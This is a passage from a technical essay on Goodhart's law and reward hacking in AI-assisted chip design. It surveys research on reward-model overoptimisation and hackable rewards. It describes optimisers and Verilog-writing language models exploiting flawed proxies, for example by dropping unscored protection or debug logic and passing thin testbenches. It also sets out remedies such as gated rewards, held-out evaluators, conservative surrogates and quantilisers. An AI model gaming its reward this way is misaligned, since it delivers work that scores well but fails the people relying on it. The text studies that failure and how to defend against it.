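- quality has a finite average
- the error is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it
- extreme values of quality are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

Such errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, so we can learn almost nothing about quality from it.

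Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result. If the error is independent of quality and its tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, the expected quality of the selected designs rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

This reassuring result depends on the error being independent of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for designs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come from mediocre designs because only those can have a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, but the normal distribution's tail makes the limit 1. Either way, raising the threshold eventually stops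 improving quality.

#### Weak, strong and benign forms

A proxy that stops helping is less serious than one that does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and show that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi added a benign form and defined each case by what happens as the threshold rises:

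| Form | What happens among the selected designs |
|---|---|
| None | Score and goal stay positively correlated, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The heavy-tailed result of Kwa and colleagues is a weak form of Goodhart's law by these definitions, because selection eventually leaves quality at the average, not below it.

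Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that goal and error are jointly normal with zero averages, variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m:

expected goal ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal's variance, a, is larger than the error's variance, b. Then a + c must be positive, where c is the covariance of the goal and the error, so the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. Without that assumption, the expected goal can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A chip metric could behave this way if it overrated the worst designs the most.

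In the benign form of Goodhart's law, the goal keeps improving as selection on the score gets stricter, but its correlation with the score among the selected designs falls toward zero. This happens because the top scores are close together while their errors still vary. If the correlation is 0.80 over all designs, it is about 0.48 in the top 10 per cent by score and 0.38 in the top 1 per cent. A weak correlation among good layouts, like the one for AlphaChip's proxy cost, therefore does not prove that the proxy was useless for finding them.

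The strong form appears in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, in which the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error is heavy-tailed, and designs with a low goal tend to have larger errors. The expected goal then falls in proportion to

1 / m^(b − 1)

where b, now a different quantity, is larger for a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster as the threshold rises. But high scores are also rarer with a thinner tail. At very high thresholds, the expected goal is roughly equal to the share of designs that pass, whatever the value of b, so the difference disappears if a team selects a fixed share instead of using a fixed threshold.

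#### Do these results apply to bounded quantities?

A circuit has finitely many possible layouts, and its delay, power and area cannot fall below zero. Its quality therefore has an upper limit, and strictly speaking the metric's error cannot have a heavy tail. If the error is independent of quality and normally distributed, the expected quality of the selected designs approaches that limit.

Bounded errors can still be large enough to ruin a search. In the faulty evaluator example, no score error was much above 20 standard deviations, yet a search of 10,000 designs gained nothing. Kwa and colleagues likewise treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its actual range. In practice, the result depends on whether a search of a given size will find errors larger than the real differences between designs.

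The formula for the score can also create a heavy tail from bounded measurements. Alpha-RTL's reward divides a reference value by the candidate's area × delay × power, so it grows without limit as the reported product approaches zero. If the chance that the product falls below x is proportional to x for small x, the chance that the ratio exceeds t is proportional to 1/t for large t. The average ratio is then infinite, even though every reported product lies within a finite range.

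Independence between a metric's error and a design's true quality is the least realistic condition for chips. Omitting a circuit's reset logic, for example, makes the circuit smaller, which improves its area score but lowers its quality. Theorems that assume independence can therefore be too optimistic even when the errors are small.

### Over-optimised reward models

The most detailed measurements of quality first rising and then falling under optimisation come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a surrogate model, like one that predicts a chip's timing.

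Testing such a proxy against people's real preferences would have taken a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They proceeded as follows:

1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues kept 10 per cent of these comparisons for testing.
2. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.
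3. They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.
4. They scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, or about 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold score were:

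best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, with different values for the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the formula for this curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

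Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation did less damage. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and α to the regressional form, which reduces the gain but cannot reverse it. They attribute β mainly to the extremal form, because optimised answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but answers longer than any in that data might not be.

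A common precaution is to penalise KL divergence during training. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty cannot guarantee good results if the proxy score has a heavy tail. A model can then raise its average proxy score without limit, with hardly any divergence, by giving answers with enormous errors on rare occasions.

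But heavy tails may not explain the fall in the gold score. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors were independent of quality, quality should then have kept rising. They suggest that the errors depend on quality because features that inflate the proxy score also make answers worse. They do not rule out heavier tails in the models that Gao and colleagues used.

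*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It replaces the gold score with the share of comparisons that an answer won, as judged by GPT-4. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not single out this formula.

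Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Aouad and colleagues model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they give no information about the rest. The expected best of 2M draws grows as the square root of log M, much as in the selection formula, and no training method can gain more than that from the data. Choosing the best of n answers takes a KL divergence of about log n, so the limit K on that divergence also restricts the gain. Raising K much beyond log M risks fitting the proxy's errors.

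In this model, the possible gain grows very slowly as data is added. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 per cent.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the results for this proxy do not show which of the two is correct. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M when the comparisons contained no noise.

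The rule limits how high the peak can be, but it does not predict how steeply quality falls beyond it. It also may not apply to chips, because the model of Aouad and colleagues treats each answer's reward as independent of the others. PPAPlace's predictor learned from 500 placements of each circuit, and neighbouring layouts tend to have similar timing, so each measurement also gives information about layouts that nobody has routed.

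## What happens to a quality that the objective leaves out?

An objective can measure speed, power and area perfectly and still lead to a bad chip, because no other quality adds to the score. If such a quality uses area or power, the optimiser can raise the score by removing it.

### A model with an omitted quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a program whose proxy names only some of them. For a chip, the attributes might be throughput, battery life and protection against errors. The model assumes that:

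- more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same
- all attributes draw on a shared limit, so beyond some point more of one means less of another
- each attribute has a lowest possible value
- the proxy rises with every attribute it names and ignores at least one
- the program moves gradually through feasible designs and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final design, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the program could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resource to increase a named one. That would raise the proxy, so the search would not have finished.

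Losing the omitted attribute may be harmless if nobody minds the loss. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is serious. For any level of true value, the feasible designs at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the design impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, full optimisation brings true value to or below any given level, however low.

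The proof repeats the exchange. Among the feasible designs worth at least some value u, one has the highest proxy score. From that design, the program can trade some of the omitted attribute for a little more of a named one. The new design scores higher than every design worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. Any search that fully optimises the proxy eventually passes this score too, so the result holds for every such search method.

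### Sharing area between speed and protection

Suppose a team has 100 units of area for throughput logic, x, and error protection, y. The true value is ln x + ln y, but the objective is only ln x. The current design uses 20 units for each and leaves 60 empty.

| Throughput area, protection area | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 20), the start | 3.00 | 5.99 |
| (80, 20) | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| (95, 5) | 4.55 | 6.16 |
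| (99, 1) | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| (50, 50), the best split | 3.91 | 7.82 |

At first the optimiser fills the empty area with throughput logic, which takes no area from protection, so the proxy and the true value both rise. Once the area is full, any more throughput logic has to replace protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the gain in true value per unit of the shared resource an attribute's *sensitivity*. In this example, the sensitivity is 1/x for throughput and 1/y for protection. At (80, 20), moving a unit of area from protection to throughput loses about four times as much true value as it gains, and the ratio gets worse with every move. When protection falls below about 4.2 units, the design is worse than the one the team started with.

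The true value can rise before it falls even when the chip has no empty area. If the design starts at (10, 90), where the true value is 6.80, moving area to throughput raises that value until the split is even and lowers it after that. A team that checks the true value only after the first few improvements would wrongly conclude that the objective is sound.

The eventual loss depends on how bad a chip with no protection is. The logarithm makes it infinitely bad, but a real chip without extra protection still works most of the time. If the true value were ln x + ln(y + 10), the starting design would have a value of 6.40 and the fully optimised design, which has no protection, 6.91. Stopping at (80, 20) would be better still, at 7.78. If the true value were x + y, every way of filling the area would be equally good, and leaving protection out of the objective would do no harm.

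### Constraints as floors

A team can prevent the collapse without adding protection to the score. If it requires y to be at least 20, the search stops at (80, 20), worth 7.38. A floor of 50 would give the best split, but to know that, the team would have to know how much protection is worth relative to throughput. Still, any floor between 5 and 95 leaves the final design better than the starting one, so a floor can be useful even if the team has only a rough idea of the right level.

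Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter rule, under which the program must keep every unmentioned attribute at its initial value. If the proxy's weights for the named attributes are correct at that starting point, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. They acknowledge that such a rule is hard to enforce for a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Floors have the same weakness, because someone has to think of a quality and find a way to measure it before setting a minimum.

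*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the score is wrong and cases where the environment lacks a constraint that its designers took for granted. It recommends changing the reward in the first case and enforcing the constraint in the second. The boundary is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges, and missing error protection could fall on either side.

The optimiser will usually deliver exactly the minimum, as it does with guardbands, so the minimum has to be a level the team would be content with.

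### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The resource model describes where a full search ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question: can any improvement in the proxy, large or small, make the true result worse? They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if two available options A and B exist for which

proxy(A) > proxy(B) and true(A) < true(B)

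If no such options exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two designs when one is better.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning the omitted kitchen can make up for skipping at most one other room. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. They infer that a reward can safely omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes.

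This rule of thumb can fail when the included features have different values. Suppose a faster multiplier is worth 5 points, a bypass 4 and a debug port 2, but the objective omits the debug port. A chip with only the multiplier then scores 5 and a chip with the bypass and the debug port scores 4, although the second chip is worth 6 and the first only 5. The rule is safe only if the omitted features together are worth no more than the smallest difference in score between any two possible designs. In chip design this difference is close to zero, because area and delay vary in very small steps.

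In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The same holds if only policies close to the best are allowed, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

The condition becomes much stricter when a policy can choose designs at random. Suppose that designs A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. Both measures rank the designs in the same order. But a policy that produces A half the time and C otherwise averages 1.5 on both measures, which is better than B on the proxy but worse in true value. Every such reversal is ruled out only if the gaps between the designs' proxy scores are in the same proportions as the gaps between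 their true values.

A language model that writes Verilog is a stochastic policy, and training usually raises its average reward. Training on this proxy could make the model stop reliably producing B and produce a mixture of excellent and useless designs instead. That would do little harm if the team generated many designs and could recognise the best one, but it would matter if the team used the first one.

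The result is more favourable when a team picks one design from a finished list instead of mixing designs. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. A list of only two designs fails this condition. If one is better, a proxy that distinguishes them either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

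The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of options. Just before the first reversal, the two options in that pair must tie, and the reward at that point is the required proxy. For example, if three designs are worth 3, 2 and 0, the proxy could score them 1, 1 and 0.

The theorem shows that such a proxy exists but gives a chip team no practical way to find it, because the construction starts from the true reward. A list of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs, and reversing a single pair makes the proxy hackable. Even among six layouts of BlackParrot, AlphaChip's proxy cost ranked most pairs in the opposite order to their total negative slack. For a real list, knowing how often the proxy reverses the best-scoring designs, and by how much, is more useful than knowing whether it reverses any pair at all.

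### Which qualities decline on a real chip?

An omitted quality tends to decline if providing it uses a resource that the objective rewards saving. Error protection is an extreme case. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a circuit vote on the result, so one faulty copy cannot change it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) reports that triplicating every gate and voter led to an overhead of 4.5 to 7.5 times in combinational logic (the gates between registers).

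Synthesis tools are built to remove redundant logic. *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* (2015) defines a gate as redundant if deleting it doesn't change the circuit's function, and notes that all commercial synthesis tools include a program for finding such gates. A backup copy fits this definition because it changes nothing until a fault occurs, so designers have to instruct the tool to keep it.

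Better optimisers delete more logic. The open-source tool Yosys simplifies chains of multiplexers (circuits that select one of several signals) mainly when their control signals are identical. *SmaRTLy* (2025) uses a logic solver to find less obvious relations between the control signals, and so removes more multiplexers. Most deletions are probably real savings. According to *SynCircuit* (2025), 70 to 100 per cent of the register bits in real designs usually survive synthesis, and much of the rest may be waste. Removing redundant logic can also make a chip easier to test at the factory, because a fault in that logic may be impossible to detect.

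Even when the copies survive, a placer that minimises wire length may put them so close together that one fault affects two of them. The redundancy survey describes tests by Sterpone and Violante in which injected faults caused wrong answers in up to 13.18 per cent of cases in large circuits placed without constraints. When the placement kept the copies apart, the rate was about 0.23 per cent for a circuit called Mul4. The two rates may come from different circuits, so the benefit on any one circuit could be smaller than the difference between them.

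Constraints already protect timing, supply voltage and compliance with the factory's design rules, but security has had less protection. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) observed that industrial tools could optimise power, performance and area, but not security. It lists five threats, including theft of the design and attacks that read secrets from a chip's power consumption, and argues that protecting against one can weaken protection against another. A single security score would therefore need to weight these protections against each other. *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (2020) had also named security metrics as an unsolved problem.

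Individual threats are easier to measure. An attacker may read signals by touching a chip's wires with a fine probe, so designers can cover sensitive wires with a metal shield. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) describes a measure of the area that remains exposed and suggests modelling how this area trades off against power, timing and chip area. A team could also set a minimum level of protection by capping the exposed area.

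A quality that the objective leaves out can change unpredictably instead of getting steadily worse. Some hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a design) use *don't-care transitions*, changes of state for which the specification defines no behaviour. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) found that synthesis tools added such transitions in some cases and removed them in others. When saving area has no consistent effect on a quality, a team has to check that quality after synthesis instead of assuming it has declined.

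Debug access and ease of later revision are more at risk. A debug port takes up area without raising benchmark throughput. The same is true of performance counters, which may have been missing from some processors in OpenAI's test. Designers often scatter spare gates across a chip so that they can later repair a bug by changing only the wiring. Until then the gates do nothing, so an optimiser can improve its area score by removing them. These features are also easy to forget when writing an objective, because they help only after something has gone wrong.

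### Do the theorems describe ordinary searches?

The main objection is that these results concern extreme cases. One theorem assumes that the program optimises the proxy completely, and a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if no search would find the reversal. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and say that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice. They suggest ignoring small reversals, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for a related problem, errors in a program's predictions of its environment.

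A narrower guarantee may also be enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a set of two policies, the best policy under the proxy and a reference policy. The equivalent for a chip would be a guarantee that the winning design is no worse than the one it replaces, even if the objective misranks designs that nobody will build.

Some qualities that the objective leaves out reach their minimum long before the search is complete. Reducing a processor's delay may take thousands of steps, but deleting its debug port can take one edit, so even a weak optimiser that never gets near the best possible score can remove the port.

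Nor does an optimiser have to ignore a quality completely to neglect it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employer can't measure. In their version, the score drives a share λ of an AI system's behaviour and the designer's real aims drive the rest. If w is the true weight of a quality and r its weight in the score, the system acts as if the weight were

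λr + (1 − λ)w for a scored quality

(1 − λ)w for an unscored quality

With all these weights set to 1 in the area example, λ = 0.5 gives a split of about (67, 33), worth 7.71, close to the best value of 7.82. With λ = 0.9 the split is (91, 9), worth 6.72, and with λ = 0.99 the value falls to 4.59, below the starting value. A conventional placer optimizes only its score, so its λ is 1. A language model may have learned from human-written code to include reset logic and debug registers even when the score doesn't reward them, though training it on an incomplete score could make it include them less often.

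Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reply to the objection more directly. They agree that most reported reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually correct an objective once they have seen a particular failure. But instead of constructing a worst case, they draw the true rewards of possible outcomes at random, and calculate how much information about them a proxy needs before a highly capable optimiser can use it safely:

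information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable optimiser could bring about the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the required performance lies above what optimising an unrelated reward would achieve. If the required performance is 0.5, the unrelated reward achieves 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a modest amount of data for a chip project. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts in their own example by supposing that describing one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them.

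Their main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome carries no information about the reward of any other, an assumption they list as a limitation. It doesn't hold for chip design, because a team that finds one layout without a debug port can reject all such layouts with a single rule. The argument is therefore more worrying for an AI system acting in the open world than for a program choosing among circuits.

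A 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, offers some evidence about less extreme cases. The researchers wrote imperfect proxies for several simulated tasks and trained programs on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Because the proxies were built to study this problem, the result does not show how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary engineering, but it does show that a search can do harm without being exhaustive.

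## How can an objective be made harder to game?

Timing measured after global routing is a more accurate objective than wire length, and hard minimums protect the qualities a team has thought to list. But every measurement has some error, and no list is complete. Other remedies keep the same score but change how the program uses it. Each reduces performance somewhat or takes more computing time, and works against only some kinds of failure.

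### Checking a design before scoring it

A *gate* is a check that a design must pass before it earns any credit for power, delay or area. Alpha-RTL uses one, and Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, built a longer chain for training language models to write Verilog:

1. A compiler checks the syntax.
2. A simulator runs the circuit against a testbench, and every test case must pass.
3. Synthesis tools turn the code into a netlist.
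4. The tools measure power, delay and area. For each, the reward is the value for a reference design divided by the candidate's value.

A candidate that fails one step gets zero for all the later ones. This also saves time, because the tools don't synthesise broken designs.

The rewards have different scales, since a test result is 0 or 1 while a ratio has no upper limit. ChipSeek therefore standardises each reward separately across the eight candidates for each problem before adding the rewards together. As training continues, it gives less weight to syntax and other basics that the model has already learned.

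Chen and colleagues tested the method on RTLLM v2.0 with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. Training the model on worked examples raised the share of problems solved within five attempts from 53.1 to 68.5 per cent, but worsened the product of area, delay and power from 1.04 to 1.31 times that of the reference designs. Reinforcement learning with the gated rewards then raised the share to 84.1 per cent and cut the product to 0.88 times. Correct first attempts fell by 14 percentage points without the reward for passing the tests. Removing the rewards for power, delay and area hardly changed correctness but more than doubled the product.

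This approach takes more computing time, because the tools have to evaluate every candidate that passes the early checks. Its main weakness is the testbench. A designer wants the right output for every input in every state. Passing a test suite is only a quick proxy for that, and a search can exploit the cases the tests leave out.

GPT-5 wrote the testbenches for ChipSeek's training from a prompt that asked for at least ten test cases. A circuit with 8 data bits and 3 control bits has 2,048 possible inputs, so ten cases cover 0.5 per cent of them. If a circuit is wrong for a single value of a 32-bit input, a million random tests have a 0.02 per cent chance of finding the error. ChipSeek's results have a similar weakness, because most of the testbenches in RTLLM v2.0 missed too many planted faults in Bhadra's audit.

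A circuit can also pass every test and still differ from its description. One RTLLM problem asks for a barrel shifter, which moves bits by several places in one clock cycle, and describes a series of multiplexer modules that do the shifting. ChipSeek's version omits these modules and leaves the structure to the synthesis tool, which reduces the area by 13.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement, and most users would agree. But a team that wanted to reuse the modules would disagree, and tests of inputs and outputs would not reveal that they were missing.

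*Formal equivalence checking* replaces the sample of tests with a proof. The checker connects a reference circuit and the candidate to the same inputs, and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that outputs a 1 if they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output a 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits agree on every input.

The proof can take too long, especially for multipliers. It also needs a reference circuit, which may not exist when a model works from a written description, and it misses any bug copied from the reference. The simplest form of the check compares circuits register by register, so it would reject OpenAI's redesigned multiplier, which finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. Engineers would have to set up a more general comparison to avoid this.

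### Keeping one evaluator out of the search

An optimiser exploits errors in the evaluator that scores its designs. A different evaluator has different errors, so if the team measures the design again with one, gains that came from exploiting the original evaluator should shrink.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on ChipSeek, which was trained using open-source tools and a 45-nanometre cell library. They measured its circuits with three other libraries, with a commercial synthesis tool, and with settings that favoured either speed or area. The product of area, delay and power stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 times the reference value throughout, so the savings did not depend on one library or tool.

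The same test shows how much the results from two evaluators can differ. Circuits from RTLCoder, an earlier model, had a product of 2.43 with the open-source tool and 0.97 with the commercial one. The commercial tool probably removed waste that the open-source tool left in.

A second evaluator can't reveal errors that it shares with the original one. For example, every synthesis tool will report a small area for a circuit that lacks reset logic. An evaluator kept out of the search also can't guide the program towards better designs, and the team may have to start over if a design fails at the end.

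A held-out evaluator becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose between options. Suppose a team compares 20 versions of its placer by measuring one layout from each with the held-out timing tool. If the versions are equally good but measurements vary with a standard deviation of 20 picoseconds, the winner will still look about 37 picoseconds better than average. Choosing that version makes the held-out tool part of the search, so its figure for the winner is too optimistic.

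An evaluator stays reliable for longer if the team learns only whether each version passes. Ten pass-or-fail results can lead the team to at most 1,024 different final designs, so on average luck can make the final design look better than it is by little more than 3 standard deviations of measurement noise, however cleverly the team uses the results. Exact scores would give the team much more information. The team can also bring in new circuits and random seeds, and save one evaluator for a single use at the end.

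### Distrusting the surrogate model

An optimiser favours designs that a surrogate model overrates, and these are often unlike the designs the model was trained on. A *conservative* surrogate is therefore trained to predict poor performance for designs that would otherwise score well but that the training data do not support.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed this method for problems where higher values are better. During training, the program starts from designs in the data and takes 50 small steps that increase the current prediction, which leads it to the designs that an optimiser would find tempting. It then adjusts the model to minimise

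loss = ½ × average squared prediction error on the data + α × (average prediction for tempting designs − average prediction for designs in the data)

In symbols:

L(θ) = ½ E[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E[f(x⁻)] − E[f(x)])

Here f is the model with parameters θ, x is a design in the data, y is its measured value and x⁻ is a tempting design. The α term lowers predictions for tempting designs and raises them for designs in the data, so the model doesn't underestimate every design.

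Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs a search finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function changes smoothly, and that the search takes no more steps than the program took to find tempting designs.

The conservative model was compared with nine other methods on seven tasks, including the design of proteins, robots and superconductors. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Optimising against an ordinary surrogate gave an average normalised score of 0.750. Averaging the predictions of several surrogates raised this to 0.852, and the conservative model reached 0.985.

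The method's caution doesn't always produce better designs. For the weights of a robot's controller, the conservative model's median proposal scored 0.375, against 0.092 for an ordinary surrogate. But for superconductors it scored 0.386, slightly below the best design already in the data, while the ordinary surrogate scored 0.476. If α is too large, the optimiser can't move away from the designs in the data at all.

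#### PRIME

Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, applied the idea to processors for neural networks. Their system, PRIME, chooses ten parameters, such as the number of cores and the size of each memory, from about 453 million combinations. Many combinations are infeasible, for instance because the software doesn't compile for them. The simulator gives no latency for such designs, and earlier methods usually threw them away. PRIME uses them as further examples of designs to avoid:

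L(θ) = E[(f(x) − y)²] − α E[f(x⁻)] − β E[f(x′)]

Here f predicts latency, so lower is better, and x′ is an infeasible design. Training minimises the squared error on working designs, minus α times the average predicted latency of tempting designs and β times that of infeasible ones. Because these two terms are subtracted, training raises the predicted latencies of both kinds of design, which makes them look bad.

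For each application, the team trained PRIME on at most 8,000 working designs, deliberately chosen from the slowest in a random sample. An optimiser then searched the model's predictions, and the team simulated the 256 most promising designs and kept the fastest. The results for four of the nine applications, in milliseconds, were:

| Application | Best design in the data | Ordinary surrogate | PRIME without tempting designs | PRIME without infeasible designs | PRIME | Evolutionary search with the simulator |
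|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetEdgeTPU (images) | 354 | 411 | 435 | 322 | 299 | 320 |
| M4 (object detection) | 780 | 1,140 | 478 | 433 | 370 | 384 |
| M6 (object detection) | 370 | 180 | 198 | 162 | 131 | 120 |
| t-RNN decoder (speech) | 890 | 136 | 172 | 135 | 133 | 771 |

On MobileNetEdgeTPU and M4, the best of the ordinary surrogate's 256 proposals, as measured in simulation, was still slower than a design the team already had. PRIME improved on the best logged design for all nine applications, by a factor of 2.46 on average.

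Kumar and colleagues also report that PRIME's designs ran 1.54 times as fast on average as those from evolutionary search, and that PRIME used 7 per cent of the simulation time in the case they measured. Most of the speed advantage comes from two speech applications. On the other seven applications, PRIME's designs were about 4 per cent faster on average, and evolutionary search produced the faster design for two of them.

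PRIME's predictions are deliberately pessimistic, so prediction error can't be used to choose the settings α and β. Its developers instead kept the best fifth of the designs out of training and chose the values with which the model ranked those designs most accurately. This tests the model on designs better than any it was trained on, which it must also judge during a search. Other splits gave mixed results. Testing on the worst fifth produced a slower accelerator for M6, at 143 milliseconds instead of 131, but a faster one for MobileNetEdgeTPU.

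A cautious model corrects errors in predicting the objective, but it can't correct a poorly chosen objective. When Kumar and colleagues asked for one accelerator with a low average latency over all nine applications, PRIME's design beat the evolutionary one by a factor of 1.35. But it was 40 per cent slower on U-Net, an image application, because its large gains on speech outweighed this loss in the average.

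### Limiting the search

Some remedies allow for errors without identifying them, by restricting how hard the program optimises.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed **quantilisers** as a safer alternative to programs that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, a source of mostly acceptable designs, such as those human engineers produce. It ranks these designs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

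This makes any design at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, therefore:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

The bound holds even if nobody has identified the harm. Consider again the hypothetical evaluator whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, except that one design in 1,000 triggers a fault and gets an enormous score:

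| Fraction q | Chance of picking a faulty case | Expected true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.0 |

With q at 1 per cent, the quantiliser avoids the faulty cases nine times out of ten, however many designs it ranks. If the evaluator had no faults, using the quantiliser would lower the chosen design's average quality by about half a standard deviation, because the top 1 per cent average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 averages 2.9. A real team can't choose q this precisely because it doesn't know how common its evaluator's faults are.

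The bound is useful only if serious flaws are rare in the base distribution. If a tenth of the base designs have a serious flaw, a q of 10 per cent guarantees nothing. The factors also multiply over successive choices. A program that picks a floorplan, a placement and the routing settings with a q of 10 per cent each can make a bad combination up to 1,000 times as likely.

**Staying close to a trusted policy.** As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, *Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines a proxy as hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but fully optimising it earns less true reward than that policy does.

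A short calculation shows why staying close helps. Measure gains in standard deviations of the reference designs, and let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true quality among them. Then:

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × D

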